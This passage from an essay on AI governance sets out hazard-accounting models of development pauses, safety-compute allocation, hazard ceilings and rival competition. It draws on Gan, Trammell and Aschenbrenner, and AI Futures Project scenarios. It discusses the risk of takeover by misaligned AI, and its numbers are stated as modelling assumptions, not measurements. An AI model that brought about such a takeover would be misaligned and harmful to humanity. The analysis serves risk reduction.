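In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply this accounting to technology as a whole. In their simplest model, hazard depends only on the level of technology, so total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens the dangerous period and raises the chance of survival, unless advanced technology never becomes safe enough, in which case a catastrophe is certain however fast progress is. Stopping forever is the worst choice, because the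 hazard then never goes away. They imagine returning the world to 1924, when the hazard may have been lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

Their second model adds a government that can give up consumption for safety. As people get richer, they miss the consumption they give up less and would lose more in a catastrophe, so they spend more on safety. The risk of catastrophe first rises with technology and then falls. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner, but in their example, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival only from about 65 to about 66 percent.

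The result is weaker for step hazard. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, the speed of progress doesn't change the total risk. If running several risky experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another, faster progress raises the total risk unless better policy offsets the increase.

Another exception, more relevant here, is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. Faster technology then reaches dangerous levels before the safety measures are ready, and a large enough acceleration makes catastrophe certain. When safety improves this way, as the scheduling rule assumed, slowing technology down can lower the total risk.

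The main result only partly supports opponents of slowing AI. It applies to speeding up all technology at once, so it does not rule out delaying AI while medicine and computer security advance. It is also not an argument against regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that nothing in their paper supports the view that society should never give up much consumption for safety, which is one possible reading of a techno-optimist manifesto they mention, by the investor Marc Andreessen.

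Their accounting does point to a problem with any allowance that has an end date. A holder could meet a twenty-year limit by postponing the most dangerous models to year 21. This would move the risk outside the limit without reducing it, unless AI became safer in the meantime.

### The value of a month

Gan adds safety research to the same accounting. The monthly hazard in the model is

[h(F) + k(F) F'] e^(-S).

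F is the capability of the best model, and F' is how fast that capability rises. h(F) is the state hazard of a model with capability F. It is a different quantity from the h in the scheduling rule, which is the hazard per unit of capability. k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both the state and step hazards in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to S halves them.

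Suppose developers pause for a month and then continue exactly as planned. Let m be the monthly rate at which they add safety knowledge, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the current state hazard per month. The knowledge gained lowers all later hazard by roughly the proportion m, and waiting adds w. The month therefore saves

mA - w

of cumulative hazard. A pause is worthwhile when this number is positive, if only the risk matters.

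The scenario's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments and further assumptions, not measurements. The scenario begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386. At the start, state hazard is 0.00235 a month and m is 0.086. Pausing for a month at that point reduces hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 - 0.00235, or about 0.117, which is more than an entire allowance of 0.10.

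The next table shows these quantities over the 18 months, calculated with Gan's formulas. The last column gives the value of m at which a pause does not change the total.

| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | State hazard per month | Hazard saved by a month's pause | Break-even learning rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.4% |
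| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 1.4% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 4.9% |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | -0.126 | 28% |

The value of a month of pausing turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is very dangerous, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Capability also rises fastest at the end, covering the upper half of its range in the last three months. A government that waits for unmistakable signs of danger could easily miss the period when a pause helps.

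Development at full speed would exhaust an allowance of 0.10 even sooner, after about ten months, with 93 percent of the hazard still to come.

### What developers do during the pause

The table below applies Gan's formulas to different uses of compute during a pause at the start of the scenario. After the pause, development follows its original path and pace. The last row replaces the scenario's learning rate with a g of 20 percent a year, regardless of what developers do.

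| Use of compute during the pause | Fall in later hazard per month | Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | Pause needed to stay within an allowance of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 4% | 57% | 78 months |
| 5% for safety, as before | 8% | 40% | 34 months |
| Capability-research compute moved to safety | 17% | 15% | 15 months |
| All for safety | 21% | 9% | 12 months |
| Any, with g at 20% a year | 1.7% | 69% | No pause is long enough |

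The third row's fall from 75 to 15 percent in one year is the scenario's most striking result, but it is not independent evidence that pauses work. Gan chose the learning rate so that a 12-month pause with the usual safety budget would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgment of what a system of outside safety assessments could achieve, and Gan assumed that this system was equivalent to a year's pause. The other rows, including the third, follow from the learning rate and from assumptions about the returns to safety compute.

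The chosen rate is also very fast. Risk falls by 8.3 percent a month, or 64 percent a year, and the evidence so far makes even 20 percent a year look optimistic. At 20 percent, a month's pause still lowers the risk if it begins before about month 12.5. But a pause at the start lowers it by only 0.021, and no pause fits within the allowance, because waiting forever with the initial model would by itself use 0.14.

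Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the best-known case for waiting from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), as Gan summarises it, he argues that slowing capability gains could buy a year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model. With the usual safety budget and the scenario's learning rate, the first year would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and the second to 18 percent. With g at 20 percent, two years would lower it only to 62 percent. Amodei also thinks that current models let researchers make progress on safety much faster than they could a few years earlier. If he is right, the larger reductions in risk are more plausible, but a regulator still has no number to plan with.

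### When a later pause is better

An early pause protects more of what follows, so in the basic scenario it is best to pause immediately. A later pause can be better if safety research works better on stronger models or if early results stop applying to those models.

Neither change matters much alone. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario, the best time to start the pause is still month 0. If half of the knowledge from the beginning loses its value by the end, the best start moves to month 2.1, but the gain is negligible. When both are true, the best start is month 9.2, and a 12-month pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30 percent. Bostrom's multiphase model also favours a later pause, because safety research in that model becomes more productive once the real system exists.

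The gain of three percentage points would be hard to achieve under a fixed allowance. By month 9.2, full-speed development would have used 0.086 of cumulative hazard, leaving only 0.014 of a 0.10 allowance for the pause and everything after it. A ceiling on monthly hazard can also rule out a late pause, because development may exceed the ceiling before the pause begins. It can rule out an early pause too, because the knowledge gained would be too limited and outdated to protect the final models. With a ceiling of 0.15 a month and the same two changes to safety research, Gan finds that a 12-month pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8.

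### Compute that accumulates during a pause

Companies may keep building data centres during a pause on training stronger models. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so after a year's pause developers can advance twice as fast as before. If they then advance as fast as they can, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final model by only 5.2 months.

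This catching up can lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, the pause adds 0.028 of state hazard while people wait, but developers later pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly, which removes 0.201. The chance of catastrophe therefore falls from 75 to about 70 percent. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model in use during the wait is already too dangerous.

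When safety research is productive, speeding up development after a pause loses some of the pause's benefit, because safety knowledge has less time to accumulate before each new capability arrives. A 12-month pause with compute moved to safety leaves a 15 percent risk if developers then return to their original pace. In Gan's catch-up version, where the pause starts in month 1.5 and developers speed up afterwards, the remaining risk is 20 percent.

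These results assume that doubling the pace doubles the monthly step hazard, so the hazard of each step stays the same. Critics of pauses worry about an overhang, a stock of unused compute that causes a sudden and dangerous jump once the pause ends. If doubling the pace instead quadruples the monthly step hazard, while the risk at full speed remains 75 percent, the risk after the pause in the case without safety learning is about 78 percent instead of 70. A pause agreement that also limits the pace afterwards would avoid this danger.

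### A hazard ceiling with a deadline

A regulator might want to promise that monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Gan tests whether anyone can keep both promises. The scenario's ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

The test compares the time needed to produce the final model's safety knowledge with the time available. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard 5.8 times. If all compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. Developers have 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. Under any rule, they can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the scenario assumes.

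A shorter deadline makes the condition stricter. If the leading developers could delay by at most six months, the same calculation would give 0.72.

Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the final model. Gan describes one policy that works at 0.69 or above. Developers put all their compute into safety for the first 12 months, then build stronger models at the originally planned pace, a year late. By then compute has quadrupled, so they need only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and they put the rest into safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe under this policy is 8 percent. Nobody knows whether a suitable policy exists for productivities between 0.57 and 0.69.

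Under this policy, customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They would receive nothing for the first 30 months, but services grow so quickly that most of the five-year value comes later. If the scenario took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43 percent.

Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss of services. A regulator who could be sure that the research was at least as productive as the scenario assumes could choose a policy that starts with 7.5 months of safety work and gives up 4.1 percent of five-year services. This policy would also leave an 8 percent risk. But if half of the early knowledge no longer applied to the final models, even the policy that gives up more services would require a productivity of 1.07, slightly above the assumed level.

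The 75 percent risk at full speed is much higher than many other estimates. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting figure leaves the limits of 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. A regulator who kept the same ceiling would find it easier to meet.

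A monthly ceiling is also a much weaker guarantee than a risk allowance. Thirty months at 0.0492 would add up to 1.48, a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. An allowance of 0.10 would run out after about two months at that ceiling.

### Comparing the pacing proposals

The AI Futures Project lists four ways to slow a leading AI developer. The first is a temporary pause during which all compute serves customers. The others are minimum shares of compute for customers (70 percent in its example) and safety research (25 percent), a rule that developers may use only models at least nine months old for AI research, and a ceiling on monthly risk.

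Gan compares these with two variants. In one, developers pause and move compute from capability research to safety. In the other, they take compute from customers for safety research and do not slow down. The table shows the remaining chance of catastrophe when each rule delays development by up to 12 months. The last rule is the exception and causes no delay. In the right-hand column, safety research is a quarter as productive, but the risk at full speed is still 75 percent.

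| Rule | Risk with assumed productivity | Risk with a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% |
| Pause, freed compute to safety | 20% | 54% |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 69% |
| Monthly hazard ceiling | 64% | 99% |
| Older models for AI research | 68% | 87% |
| More safety compute, taken from customers | 46% | 68% |

The rules that support safety research early do best in both columns. The ceiling does badly because developers in the simulation slow down only when they reach it, then spend many months close to the limit with very capable models. The rule about older models has a similar effect because it slows research most near the end. Both can be more dangerous than developing at full speed if safety research is weak.

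The ceiling in this comparison is only one design, and developers could comply in better ways, for example by adding safety compute before they reach the limit. The comparison still supports counting cumulative hazard, because a low monthly hazard can add up to a large total over a long delay.

The rules also fail differently when safety research is less productive than assumed. A minimum share or a fixed-length pause keeps its dates, but the risk is higher. A ceiling that stays in place lengthens the delay instead. At half the assumed productivity, the delay would be 25 months, more than twice the time the scenario allows.

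### Who should give up compute for safety

More compute for safety has to come from either customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares how much hazard is removed by taking compute from each, for the same loss of services.

Taking compute from customers doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, so in the scenario the same amount of compute removes 25 percent more hazard. But customers still lose services, because better models reach them later, and so does the compute that becomes available when capability research ends.

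Who should give up compute for safety depends on how much of the total compute customers could use once development is complete. If they could use more than 63.5 percent, the compute should come from them. If they could use less, finishing early is worth less to them, and capability research should give up some compute too.

A safety programme can reduce the risk a lot without any waiting. Suppose customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the 18 months, or roughly two months' worth. If developers spend most of the extra safety compute early, when it protects against more of the later hazard, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

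The 63.5 percent threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If developers normally use more than 64 percent of their compute for capability research, slowing that research causes little delay, and the research should contribute however much compute customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could still be below 64 percent.

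The threshold also depends on the curvature η, which is 0.5 in this scenario because services are valued by their square root. If η is 0.75, the threshold rises above 100 percent, and capability research should always contribute. Taking more compute from customers has a similar effect, because each further unit is worth more to them when they have less left. Once customers are giving up more than about 30 percent of their services, any further safety compute should come from capability research, however much compute customers could use later.

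### Rivals

The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's scenario, the limit applies to every level of capability because a rival could overtake the leader partway through, not only at the end. The model does not include the rival's decisions.

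Whether a pause is worth taking depends partly on how likely a rival is to overtake the leader. As a rough illustration, suppose the present leader has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed, and a rival that takes the lead would have a 90 percent chance. A pause that lowers the leader's risk to 15 percent is then worth taking if the chance of being overtaken is below 80 percent. A pause that lowers it only to 69 percent, as in the case with g at 20 percent, is worth taking only if that chance is below about 30 percent. If the rival would be no more dangerous than the leader, either pause lowers the risk. This calculation covers only the risk of catastrophe, not other reasons for wanting to stay ahead.

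A single company has less room to wait than a country, and a short pause reduces the risk only slightly. If all three companies in the scenario paused for two weeks at the start while continuing their usual safety work, the risk would fall from 75 to 73.6 percent. If only one paused and kept what it learned to itself, the risk would be about 74.5 percent. A two-week pause may still help fix a particular fault, but it leaves little time for general safety research. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A six-month joint pause at the start of the scenario would lower the risk to 57 percent.

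### Repeated postponement

The formula mA - w gives no date for ending a pause. While developers wait, safety research lowers the hazard still ahead and the current state hazard in the same proportion, so if the first month of waiting is worthwhile, every later one is too, as long as researchers keep learning at the same rate. In the scenario, the value of a further month falls from 0.117 at the start to 0.042 after one year and 0.015 after two, but never becomes negative. Gan similarly proves that if only the hazard counts, the best choice for a given starting date is either no pause or the longest one the deadline permits.

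Someone therefore has to weigh the remaining safety gains against the benefits people are missing. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out the equivalent of 30 years of world output and the next generation of AI would raise output by 10 percent. Each month of waiting would then lose a tenth of a month's output. With the usual safety budget and no discounting, the pause should end after about 70 months, when another month would lower cumulative hazard by less than 0.0003. A rival would probably have caught up long before then.

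Safety research may also slow down as people solve the easier problems. If so, the pause should end when the learning rate falls below w/A, which is only about 2 percent a year at the start of the scenario. Existing safety tests are far too imprecise to detect such a small change. A regulator who agreed to extend a pause whenever safety was still improving could always find a reason to extend it. Setting the end date in advance prevents this, but people may then have to either resume development despite poor safety results or break their own rule.
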